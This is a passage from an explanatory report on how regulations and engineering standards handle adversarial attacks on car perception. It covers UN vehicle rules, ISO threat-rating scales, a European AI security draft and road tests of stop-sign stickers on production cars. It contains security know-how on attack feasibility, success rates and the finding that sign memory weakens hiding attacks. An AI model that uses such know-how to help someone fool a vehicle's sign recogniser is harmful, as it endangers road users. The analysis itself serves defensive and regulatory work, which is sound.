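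The manufacturer has to decide whether a software update affects an approved function, and keep a record. This is difficult for a neural network. When engineers correct a conventional program, they can often trace which functions the change affects, but retraining a network can alter its response to any image, and the requirement includes no method for comparing the old network with the new one. In 2023 UN delegates considered a draft resolution on AI in vehicles that addressed this directly. Under the draft, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, updates from AI functionality should not significantly modify certified functions unless the manufacturer seeks certification again.

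### The 2026 rules for automated driving

Regulations 155 and 156 apply to ordinary cars as well as automated ones. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 treaty, and GTR 26, under the 1998 treaty. Both deal only with automated driving systems. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A separate rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), has applied to assisted driving since September 2024.

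The new approach centers on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the January draft of the GTR, explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is free from "unreasonable risk". The OECD's principle on robustness also uses the word "unreasonable", without defining it. The manufacturer has to describe the conditions in which the system may drive, identify the hazards, and argue from evidence that it has dealt with them.

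To support the safety case, the manufacturer must also run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. Its evidence must come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the authority may ask for demonstrations or more tests. A late amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. This could matter for evasion attacks, because a simulator that draws every road sign clean and evenly lit would not show whether stickers on a sign could fool the vehicle.

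Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report the serious ones. The vehicles must also record data, with protection against tampering. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs specifies camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. Investigators might then see a sticker that made the vehicle misread a sign, if the misreading led to an event that triggered the recording.

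The draft's performance requirements are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and Sidley found no objective, quantitative thresholds. S&P Global reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, which is a demanding standard when the system faces evasion attacks. A person would rarely think a stop sign with a small sticker on it marked the end of a speed limit, so a car that did would fall short, at least on that sign. But authorities would need to look for such failures, and ordinary test drives are unlikely to reveal them.

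The rules are deliberately neutral on AI. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach "technology neutral", and Sidley notes that the draft mandates no specific technology. Neither Sidley's analysis nor the outline in the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, mentions any test in which someone attacks the model.

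For attacks, the new rules rely largely on Regulation 155. Proposed guidance on incident reports, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would make manufacturers file a report whenever they identify a cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit. An earlier version required a report only after a unit was compromised, so the current proposal would require earlier reporting. However, an attack that uses a sticker does not compromise a control unit. If the sticker caused a crash, the manufacturer would probably report a safety event, and the attack might go unrecognised.

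Regulation 185 takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GTR 26 has no such date for manufacturers. NHTSA explains that each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of a GTR, and that a country that cannot do so tells the forum why. In March 2027, after Regulation 185 takes effect, the forum may adopt guidance on how to interpret both texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The first applications under Regulation 185 could therefore arrive before authorities have agreed what good evidence looks like. The drafting group has asked for a second phase of work, with final amendments due by January 2029.

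### The UN's unfinished document on AI

A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles. The World Forum set it up in March 2025, after a proposal from the United Kingdom and Germany, to review the literature and write guidance on good practice. The EU's representative insisted at the time that the group's results should not prejudge whether countries need binding rules.

The group's draft of May 2026 addresses the subject far more directly than any of the regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists its six categories of risk:

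- the whole system, including poor documentation and governance;
- specification, such as a badly defined intended use;
- the model and its training, including opaque behaviour and lack of robustness;
- data management, including data poisoning and data that no longer match real roads;
- verification and validation, including tests that cover too little;
- operation, including limited detection of failures.

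The draft gives examples of how to manage each risk, drawn from standards, research and regulations. It covers perception, planning and end-to-end driving models, as well as driver monitoring systems.

In June 2026 the draft was still incomplete and the group asked for more time, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. The forum extended the group's mandate by a year. At the July meeting the group's leaders offered to help rework the text because of "structural shortcomings" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A restructured version followed in August. By November small teams were redrafting the introduction and two other sections, and the group still planned to submit the document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Even then it will be a reference document with illustrative practices. An approval authority could use it to ask better questions under Regulation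 155 or 185, but could not refuse approval merely because a manufacturer ignored it.

### China and the United States

China is turning the GTR into stricter national law. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), China's industry ministry said in June that mandatory standards would build on the global text with more detailed technical requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems. The resulting standard, GB 44721:2026, came out on 30 July 2026 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Some of its requirements describe specific behaviour. For example, if the person in a level 3 car does not take over when asked, the system must bring the car to a low-risk state by itself and be able to change lanes to do so. A tester can check this directly, but the check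 reveals little about whether an attacker could trigger or prevent the manoeuvre.

The United States has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems, apart from restrictions on certain foreign suppliers and a duty to report crashes. The reporting duty covers automated systems and level 2 driver assistance, and in 2026 NHTSA sought to renew it for three years in a streamlined form. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace state rules with a federal framework.

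Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the GTR into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither. An adversarial robustness standard that set a measured limit on how often a defined attack may succeed would fit this requirement better, if researchers could agree on the attack.

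### Process, document or measured result

The table sorts these instruments by what each requires for compliance. A process is a way of working that an auditor can inspect, and a measured result is a figure that a car must reach.

| Instrument | Who has a duty, and from when | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | For vehicles, only the Commission, which must take it into account from 27 July 2026 | An "appropriate" level of robustness and security, with no figure |
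| UN Regulation 155 | Manufacturers; in the EU, for new types from July 2022 | Process and documents, with sample tests that the documented measures are in place |
| UN Regulation 156 | Manufacturers in countries that apply it; in force since January 2021 | Process and records |
| UN Regulation 185 | Manufacturers in countries that apply it; from January 2027 | Process, a safety case and test evidence |
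| GTR 26 | Governments, which decide whether to adopt it | For manufacturers, nothing until a government adopts it |
| UN reference document on AI | Nobody; due in June 2027 | Nothing binding |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Manufacturers of level 3 and 4 vehicles; for new types from July 2027 | Specified driving behaviour, on top of requirements based on the GTR |
| US crash reporting | Companies with automated or level 2 systems | Documents after a crash |

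None of these instruments limits how often an attack on a model may succeed. Regulators have good reasons to prefer process requirements. New attacks appear faster than governments can amend a treaty, and manufacturers could tune their cars to a fixed attack test. A process can also cover threats that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. The drawback is that buyers and regulators have no figure for distinguishing a car that resists attacks from one that is easy to fool.

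Regulation 155 leaves room for a numerical minimum, such as a minimum adversarial accuracy for sign recognisers. Before an authority grants its first approval, it must tell the other authorities how it assesses manufacturers, in enough detail for them to understand the minimum performance levels it has adopted. It does this through a secure database, and the others have 14 days to comment. If they cannot settle a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. An authority could propose a minimum accuracy in this way without waiting for a new regulation. But the exchange is between authorities, so the public might never learn what the minimum was.

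## How do engineering standards turn the principles into tasks?

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess their cybersecurity risks but lets them choose the method. Many use methods from engineering standards, voluntary documents in which industry experts set out what to analyse, test and record. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the four standards that matter most for machine learning in cars, one of them jointly with the engineers' association SAE International.

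### Four reasons to miss a stop sign

A car may drive past a stop sign for several reasons, and each standard starts from a different one.

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns harm caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. Engineers list the hazards and give each an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. The level depends on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it.

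ISO 21448 covers cases where a vehicle function falls short even though nothing has broken. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) divides these shortfalls into technical limits, such as a camera seeing poorly when it faces a low sun, and gaps in the specification. Engineers then look for the conditions that make a shortfall dangerous.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional standard.) The specification also covers systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but does not need to perceive the road.

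ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers attacks. It applies to a vehicle's electronics from first concept to decommissioning and does not prescribe any particular technology.

| Standard | Cause of failure | Why the car misses the stop sign | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A fault | A failing memory chip corrupts the camera image | Detect the fault and bring the car to a safe state |
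| ISO 21448 | A shortfall without a fault | Low sun dazzles a working camera | Find the dangerous conditions and reduce their effect |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An error in an AI element | The training images included no snow-covered signs | Set requirements for the data and model, and argue from evidence that the model meets them |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | An attack | Someone has put an adversarial sticker on the sign | Rate the risk and decide how to treat it |

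One component can fall under several of these standards. In a sign recogniser, ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the neural network, while ISO 26262 would cover the conventional code that crops and resizes the image beforehand.

### How far ISO/PAS 8800 covers attacks

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) addresses dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". Output insufficiencies are outputs too poor for the task, such as a missed sign. Systematic errors come from mistakes in development, and random hardware errors from failing components. All three can occur without an attacker, and the document's scope does not mention one. Its clause titles do not mention security, and the table relating it to other publications omits ISO/SAE 21434.

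The document is still useful against attacks. A sticker that hides a sign produces an output insufficiency whether or not someone put it there to cause harm, so making the recogniser less sensitive to odd patterns may help in both cases. Skoglund and colleagues also list gradient-based search among the ways to test an AI system. Testers use the model's own mathematics to find inputs it is likely to get wrong, which is much the same technique as a white-box evasion attack.

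A safety team normally asks which conditions the car will meet and how often, and may not consider deliberately chosen inputs unless the security team raises them. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) notes that coordination with other disciplines "can support" the analysis of specific risks, which is weaker than a requirement. If a company has separate safety and security departments, each could reasonably believe that the other was handling deliberately chosen inputs, such as stickers.

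ISO also considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. The document instead offers principles for building an assurance argument for each project, and leaves hazard analysis to the other safety standards. ISO already lists the document as due for revision.

### A battery gauge as a test case

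Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE tried out the division between ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 on a neural network that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. The estimate affects safety as well as range. If it is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment. The team left out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors.

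The first step was to divide the estimator into the network and a simple monitor without AI. The monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 with established methods and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. This reduces what they have to prove about the network, but only for failures that the monitor can catch. The network must still meet some safety requirements for other failures.

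The team then tested the network with artificial faults. The network makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature, each stored as a 64-bit number. The researchers forced one bit of one input to stay at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery, and compared the new estimates with the originals. They did this for 62 of the 64 bits, leaving out the first two because changing them might have crashed the program.

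Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature readings most, but these distortions changed the estimates least, apparently because the network gives temperature little weight. Many faults had no effect. The program scales every reading to between 0 and 1, and in numbers of that size bits 3 to 10 are already 1, so forcing them to 1 changes nothing.

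The experiment tested one kind of fault in one network, which other researchers had trained on only six discharge cycles. It compared the network's estimates with its earlier ones rather than with the battery's true charge, and the team left testing the monitor for later. The experiment also involved no attacker. A stuck bit often produces a large jump that a range check could catch, whereas an attacker who could alter the readings would probably choose believable values that push the estimate slowly in one direction. Skoglund and colleagues point out that security engineers use the same technique and call it "attack injection", so the test rig could be used for security testing as well if someone replaced the random faults with chosen ones.

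### A sticker goes through TARA

ISO/SAE 21434 deals with attackers through threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *An Orchestration Model for TARA across Vehicle Manufacturers and Suppliers* (Song, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven activities of TARA. For example, a team could apply them to an automated car that finds stop signs with a camera, where an attacker might use a sticker to make the recogniser miss a sign.

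**1. Identify the assets.** An asset is anything of value whose confidentiality, integrity or availability an attacker could compromise. The sticker compromises the integrity of the recogniser's output but not that of the camera image, which accurately records the altered sign. A team that lists only the image as an asset could therefore miss the attack. The team also describes the damage that could follow, in this case a car entering a junction without stopping and hitting a cyclist.

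**2. Identify the threat scenarios.** A threat scenario is the cause of the damage. In this case, someone alters a stop sign so that the recogniser fails to detect it, which compromises the integrity of the recogniser's output.

**3. Rate the impact.** The team rates the damage separately for safety, finances, operation and privacy, as severe, major, moderate or negligible. A collision with a cyclist can kill, so the safety impact is severe, while the privacy impact is negligible.

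The rating can depend on who makes it. Song and colleagues analyzed a hypothetical level 3 electric car in which a forged message could make a rear control unit accelerate the car. The impact was severe when they considered the unit alone, but fell to major when they considered the whole car, because a central computer could detect the abnormal acceleration and limit it. For a failed software update, the rating rose from negligible to major. Similarly, a supplier might rate a missed stop sign as severe, while a carmaker might rate it as major because the car also has a map of stop signs. The lower rating would be justified only if the map was up to date and the car acted on it when the camera missed a sign.

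Song and colleagues propose a formula for this adjustment:

*vehicle rating = log_b(system rating + ε) × γ*

Here *γ* reflects the type of vehicle, its backup systems and the local regulations, while *b* and *ε* are constants that the company sets. The result is meant as a step towards assigning one of the four levels, not as a measurement. Because each company can choose its own values, the formula makes judgements more consistent within a firm but not more accurate.

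**4. Analyse the attack paths.** An attack path is the series of deliberate actions that brings about the threat scenario. For the sticker, the attacker develops a pattern, produces it and attaches it to the sign. Song and colleagues arrange such actions in a tree. The rating reflects the difficulty of all the steps an attacker must complete, but where there are alternatives, only the easiest one counts.

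Covering a whole stop sign is easier than designing a sticker that fools a car's recogniser, so a team that applied this rule by analysing only the easiest route could miss the sticker attack. A covered sign also affects human drivers, who are likely to report it. A small sticker could stay up for weeks because it may fool only cars with a particular recogniser.

**5. Rate the attack feasibility.** ISO/SAE defines feasibility as the ease of carrying out the attack path successfully. Companies can choose their rating method. An annex to the standard offers a points scale with five factors, where more points mean a harder attack.

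| Factor | Points | Sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 4 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 | 0 |
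| **Total** | | **11** |

The scores for the sticker are based on the assumption that an expert needs up to a month to develop a pattern that still works as distance and light change. The necessary knowledge is available in published research, and an ordinary computer and printer are enough. The window of opportunity is rated easy because the sign stands unguarded by the road. The attack totals 11 points, which makes its feasibility high on a scale where 0 to 13 is high, 14 to 19 is medium, 20 to 24 is low, and 25 or more is very low.

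**6. Determine the risk value.** The team combines impact and feasibility into a value from 1 to 5, usually with a table. In the standard's example table, a severe impact and high feasibility give 5.

**7. Decide how to treat the risk.** The team can reduce the risk, for example by adding a map check or making the recogniser more robust, or avoid it by not letting the car drive itself where it depends on reading signs. It can share the risk, perhaps through a contract that makes the supplier responsible for part of the problem, though that alone doesn't make the cyclist safer. It can also retain the risk, in which case the company records why.

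The results go into a cybersecurity case, the security counterpart of a safety case. ISO/SAE requires it to show that the risks "are not unreasonable", but again gives no numerical limit.

### What the eleven points measure

The points measure the effort an attacker must make, and none of the five factors measures how often the attack fools the recogniser. Suppose the same sticker makes one recogniser miss the sign on 2% of approaches and another on 90%. If both attacks take a month of an expert's time, both score 11. If the maker of the second recogniser retrains it to improve its adversarial accuracy and cuts the rate to 30%, the score remains 11 unless attackers now need more time or knowledge.

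The standard's definition refers to carrying out the attack *successfully*, so a sticker that rarely works should arguably count as harder. A careful team can allow for this by estimating the time needed to develop a sticker that works reliably. But the team then has to decide what "reliably" means and test how often the sticker fools the recogniser, and the scale provides no guidance on either task.

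A measure can also lower the feasibility rating without changing the recogniser. If the manufacturer stops publishing details of its recogniser and the team decides that an attacker now needs restricted information, the score rises from 11 to 14, and attack feasibility falls from high to medium. But a sticker developed on a substitute model may still work, because the recogniser itself is the same.

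Small differences in judgement can also change the rating. If the team estimates that the expert would need two months instead of one, elapsed time rises from 4 points to 17 and the total from 11 to 24, which lowers the attack's feasibility by two bands, to low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that TARA inherently relies on expert judgement, particularly for ratings of impact and feasibility.

The choice of method can make an even larger difference. ISO/SAE 21434 also permits a simpler rating based on how the attacker reaches the target. A remote attack over a network rates as high, and one that requires physical access as very low. This makes sense for hacking, since a remote attacker can reach many more cars than a thief who needs physical access. A sticker fits the categories badly because the attacker touches the sign, not the car. A team that classed it as physical would give a very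 low rating to an attack that the points scale rates as high.

TARA is still useful for evasion attacks because it requires a company to write down that the sticker exists, who might use it and what the company will do about it. It also gives sensible priorities when effort is the main obstacle to an attack, as it is for many attacks on electronics. But an approval authority can learn from a "medium feasibility" rating only how hard the company thinks the attack would be. It would need a separate test to learn how the car responds.

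### When AI agents do the work

The scale gives heavy weight to time and expertise. An attack that takes several experts more than six months scores 27 on those two factors alone, which puts it in the lowest band of feasibility. This weighting made sense when only skilled people could do skilled work, but AI agents can now do some of that work for anyone who can pay for them.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent AI models could break into simulated company networks that had defeated earlier ones.

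These were not vehicles, and a car presents obstacles that a company network does not. An agent cannot by itself buy a control unit, open it or park next to the target. Even so, the trend suggests that teams should no longer assume that a month of expert work is hard for an attacker to obtain.

For example, a hypothetical attack through a car's wireless connection needs an expert (6 points), up to six months (17), public information (0), an easy window of opportunity (1) and specialised radio equipment (4). The total is 28, so the team rates feasibility as very low and may well retain the risk. If an agent lets a layperson do the same work in a week, the total drops to 6 and feasibility becomes high, even though the car hasn't changed.

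The sticker attack was already in the top band, so agents would not change its rating, although they could increase the number of people who could try it. The ratings most in need of review are those where a company accepted a risk mainly because the attack seemed to need too much skilled labour.

ISO/SAE 21434 allows for such reviews, since it requires manufacturers to keep monitoring for new information after the car goes on sale. Song and colleagues also treat TARA as an activity to repeat, because an attack path that once looked difficult may become easy. The standard has no separate factor for AI assistance, so teams have to decide how to count it. The simplest solution is to score the expertise that the human attacker still needs, treat a widely available agent as standard equipment, and record which tools the team assumed and the date.

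### Grading the rigour of the work

ISO and SAE are preparing ISO/SAE PAS 8475, which adds two kinds of grade to the standard. Cybersecurity assurance levels (CALs) grade how thoroughly engineers work. Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) grades how difficult an attack should be once the defences are in place.

An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 already contains a first version of CALs. The draft reduces them to three levels, basic, intermediate and advanced, according to *Overview of PAS 8475*, a presentation by Lightman, who co-chairs the group writing the draft. Engineers assign a level to each cybersecurity goal. For the sticker, the goal might be that nobody can make the car ignore a stop sign by altering the sign. The requirements derived from the goal inherit its level, and engineers develop each component to the highest level among its requirements.

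*Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (Wooderson, 2025) explains that a CAL depends on the impact and on the attacker's route to the target, but not on the attack's feasibility. According to Lightman, the level should rest on stable factors, whereas risk can change over time. CALs therefore avoid the problem with AI agents, because the level stays the same when an attack becomes easier. The sticker's route is still hard to classify.

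A higher cybersecurity assurance level calls for a wider range of activities, more depth and more independent checking. In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (2025), Wooderson, of the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposes that the lowest level should not require an independent assessment. At the middle level, the assessor would come from outside the team and report to a different superior. At the highest level, the assessor would be independent of the whole department in management, resources and the authority to release the product. This copies the ISO 26262 scheme for automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs).

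The draft's examples of tests come from conventional software and hardware. They include penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers, and fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs. One method for choosing test cases sorts inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tests a few from each. This works for a program that compares a speed with a limit, but it suits a neural network poorly because an adversarial example looks as if it belongs to one group and gets the answer for another. A team could therefore do everything on such a list at the highest level without searching for adversarial examples, such as those made with stickers.

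Wooderson also regards defining the levels as an open problem for a supply chain in which a chip designer and a carmaker do quite different work. One suggestion is a separate profile for each tier, from the carmaker down to the chip designer. The proposed tiers do not include suppliers of training data or trained models.

TAF comes closer to specifying a result. In Lightman's example, a carmaker orders a component that will sit behind a secure gateway and asks for "TAF 1" on its communication path. This means the supplier's protective measures must reduce attack feasibility to medium. The carmaker does not have to reveal the design of the rest of the car, and the supplier can choose how to meet the target. For a sign recogniser, the same request would mean raising the sticker attack's score from 11 points to at least 14.

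That is a target, which the principles and the UN rules lack. But TAF uses the feasibility ratings of ISO/SAE 21434, so it has the same gap. The supplier could meet the target by making the attack take more work or by keeping more information secret, and the carmaker would still not know how often a finished sticker works. The contract would need a second figure, such as adversarial accuracy for a stated attack. TAF also appears only in an informative annex, so companies can follow the whole specification without using it.

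PAS 8475 is late. In December 2025 Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026, but the July 2026 edition listed in *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, was still a draft. Wooderson expected TR 8477 in the same quarter. It is a technical report on how to verify and validate vehicle cybersecurity, for which ISO/SAE 21434 has only very high-level requirements.

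### A European standard for attacks on AI

The standard that deals most directly with attacks on models, prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), comes from outside the car industry. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting it to support the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. It applies to high-risk AI in any sector and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

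The draft covers data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. For each problem, it sets out measures to prevent, detect and respond to an attack, repair the damage, and limit the consequences. To counter the sticker, a developer might train the recogniser on altered signs, flag signs where the camera and the map disagree, slow the car down when that happens, retrain the model afterwards, and meanwhile restrict where the car may drive itself.

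A separate clause on testing requires developers to identify the relevant adversarial attacks, design and run tests, and state what they assume the attacker knows. It also covers acceptance criteria. An adversarial accuracy figure is meaningless without these elements, and the four vehicle standards do not bring them together in this way.

However, the draft leaves developers considerable freedom. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, they may use another if they justify it in their documentation. The draft also, realistically, offers no guarantee against all possible attacks. Its definition of an adversarial example may cause disagreement because it refers to a "small perturbation" of a normal input, and a bright sticker on a sign is easy to see. Defining model evasion more broadly, as any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs, would include the sticker.

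The standard is unlikely to affect cars soon. Article 15 does not apply to them directly, so a carmaker would use the standard either voluntarily or because the Commission had drawn on it for a future vehicle rule. Under the draft, developers can also apply the standard to systems that the Act does not class as high-risk. A carmaker could use a TARA to select the attacks that matter, then use the standard's tests to measure how often they succeed.

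CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for comment on 7 May 2026, and the public enquiry in Germany ended on 15 July, according to DIN. Publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. After that, the EU must still cite the standard in its Official Journal before developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act.

A companion standard on quality management, EN 18286, reached that stage on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation. It supports the Act's duty to run a quality management system, one of the duties Taylor Wessing expects not to carry over to carmakers.

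## How often do attacks on vehicle perception work on real cars?

A TARA rating estimates the effort an attack takes, so success rates have to come from experiments. For production cars, the best evidence is a test of stickers on road signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested four car models sold in the United States against three attacks published by other researchers. Most of the stickers had no effect, but two hid a stop sign from one of the cars every time.

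### Thirty combinations on a car-park roof

The team tested hiding attacks, in which a sticker on a genuine sign stops the car from recognising it. It chose RP₂ (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), the only three that had worked on physical signs against models other than the ones their designers had used. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them from the papers with advice from the original researchers. On the original models, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the published ones, and SIB did considerably better, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the later results.

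Carmakers keep their recognisers secret, so the team had to rely on transferability, designing each sticker to fool one of two publicly available networks and then trying it on the cars. The team used a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. One car recognised both, one recognised only stop signs and two recognised only speed limits, so there were five functions to test. Three attacks, two public networks and five functions give 30 combinations.

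Each combination had three runs. A driver approached the sign from about 50 metres at 5 mph, on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. Without stickers, the cars displayed the right sign in every run.

With stickers, 28 of the 30 combinations failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models. Their figures also predicted poorly which attacks would work. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its designers had fooled a commercial car with it, but it never worked on these four cars. RP₂ had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two that succeeded.

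### How much can 30 combinations show?

With only two successes in 30 combinations, the 95% confidence interval, meaning the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from about 1% to 22%. This is too narrow, because it treats the combinations as independent when both successes came from the same function of the same car. If we count functions instead, the stickers defeated one of the five, and the interval runs from below 1% to 72%.

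Three runs per combination also leave the success rates uncertain. A sticker that failed all three times could still work on as many as 71% of approaches, and one that succeeded all three times could work on as few as 29%. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would have changed the results, since a car gets many chances to detect the sign on each approach and the outcome never varied. That is plausible for one place and one kind of weather. More runs would also have been impractical, since testing one car took over two hours and 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten, with the light changing throughout.

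They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested one model from each of four, and included the fifth only to hide which four they had tested.

### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why the attacks did so badly, Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars keep a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, usually drops an object within about three seconds after it disappears. These three cars apparently stored the sign's type and position and cleared them only after driving past.

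This sign memory, which the team calls spatial memorization, makes hiding a sign much harder. If a sticker hides the sign from 50 metres down to 10, fails for one second, and then works again, the car stores the sign during that second and displays it as usual.

| Car and function | Remembers the sign? | Stickers that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
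| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Sign memory can't be the whole explanation, though. C1 showed no sign memory, yet none of the six stickers worked on it, while two worked on C2, which does have sign memory for stop signs. The cars presumably also differ in their cameras and networks, and four cars are too few to separate these causes. The team describes sign memory as "one potential major factor", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

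### Every moment or only one

If a car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store the sign, but an appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that does not exist, has to work only once.

Suppose there are *m* such moments and the attack works at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Then:

hiding succeeds with probability *pᵐ*

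appearing succeeds with probability *1 − (1 − p)ᵐ*

With ten moments and *p* = 0.5, a hiding attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time and an appearing attack about 99.9%. A researcher who measured only the average over video frames would report 50% for both.

On a real approach, the outcomes at different moments are correlated. A sticker that fools the network at 20 metres will probably fool it at 19, because the pattern and the light have hardly changed. If the outcome were the same at all ten moments, both attacks would succeed half the time, so real cars should lie somewhere between that case and full independence. The stickers that beat C2 must have been very consistent. With ten independent moments per approach, a sticker would have to work at about 98% of them to have an even chance of hiding the sign on three approaches in a row.

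Wang and colleagues built two metrics on the same reasoning, but let the success rate vary with distance. They split the distance *d* over which the car can normally detect the sign into *n* equal segments, and measure the share of frames *fᵢ* in which the attack works in each one. A car that travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a sign has *d/(vt)* chances to do so. The metrics are:

*SysHA = ∏ (fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))* for hiding attacks

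*SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))* for appearing attacks

These formulas reduce to the two simpler ones if *fᵢ* is the same in every segment. They also treat the moments as independent, but they show how a hiding attack can fail because of one stretch of road where it works poorly. For example, RP₂ hid the sign in every frame between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres.

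The team printed the stickers, photographed them outdoors at different distances and ran the images through research models. It then averaged the metric over three ordinary road speeds and a range of values for *t*.

| Attack | Average over frames, model it was designed for | SysHA, same model | Average over frames, six unfamiliar models | SysHA, unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
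| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The average SysHA on the unfamiliar models was 12.6%, which is much closer than the published 51.6% to the 6.67% on real cars. This supports the sign-memory explanation but doesn't prove it, because the confidence interval for the real cars is wide enough to fit many explanations.

SysHA is also sensitive to *t*, which nobody has measured precisely. The cars stored a sign after seeing it for one second, so *t* is at most one second and could be much shorter. At 30 mph, the RP₂ figures for its own model give a SysHA of about 15% if *t* is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. SysHA is therefore better for comparing attacks than for predicting how often one will work on a particular car.

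The formula also suggests that stickers that failed in the slow rooftop tests might do better at ordinary street speeds. A car takes more than 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign at 5 mph, but just over two at 30 mph, so the cars on the roof had about six times as many chances to store the sign. However, motion blur at the higher speed could make the stickers less effective.

### False signs

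If sign memory protects cars against hiding attacks, it should make them more vulnerable to appearing attacks. Averaged over frames, the hiding version of SIB looks about three times as effective as the appearing version on the model SIB was designed for. But when Wang and colleagues account for sign memory, the appearing version is more effective, with a success rate of 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. On models SIB was not designed for, the rates are 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

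They calculated these results from research models and did not test appearing attacks on the four cars. Their review of earlier work found only two tests of sign attacks on commercial vehicles, each on a single car model. There is therefore less evidence from real cars for appearing attacks, the type that should benefit most from sign memory.

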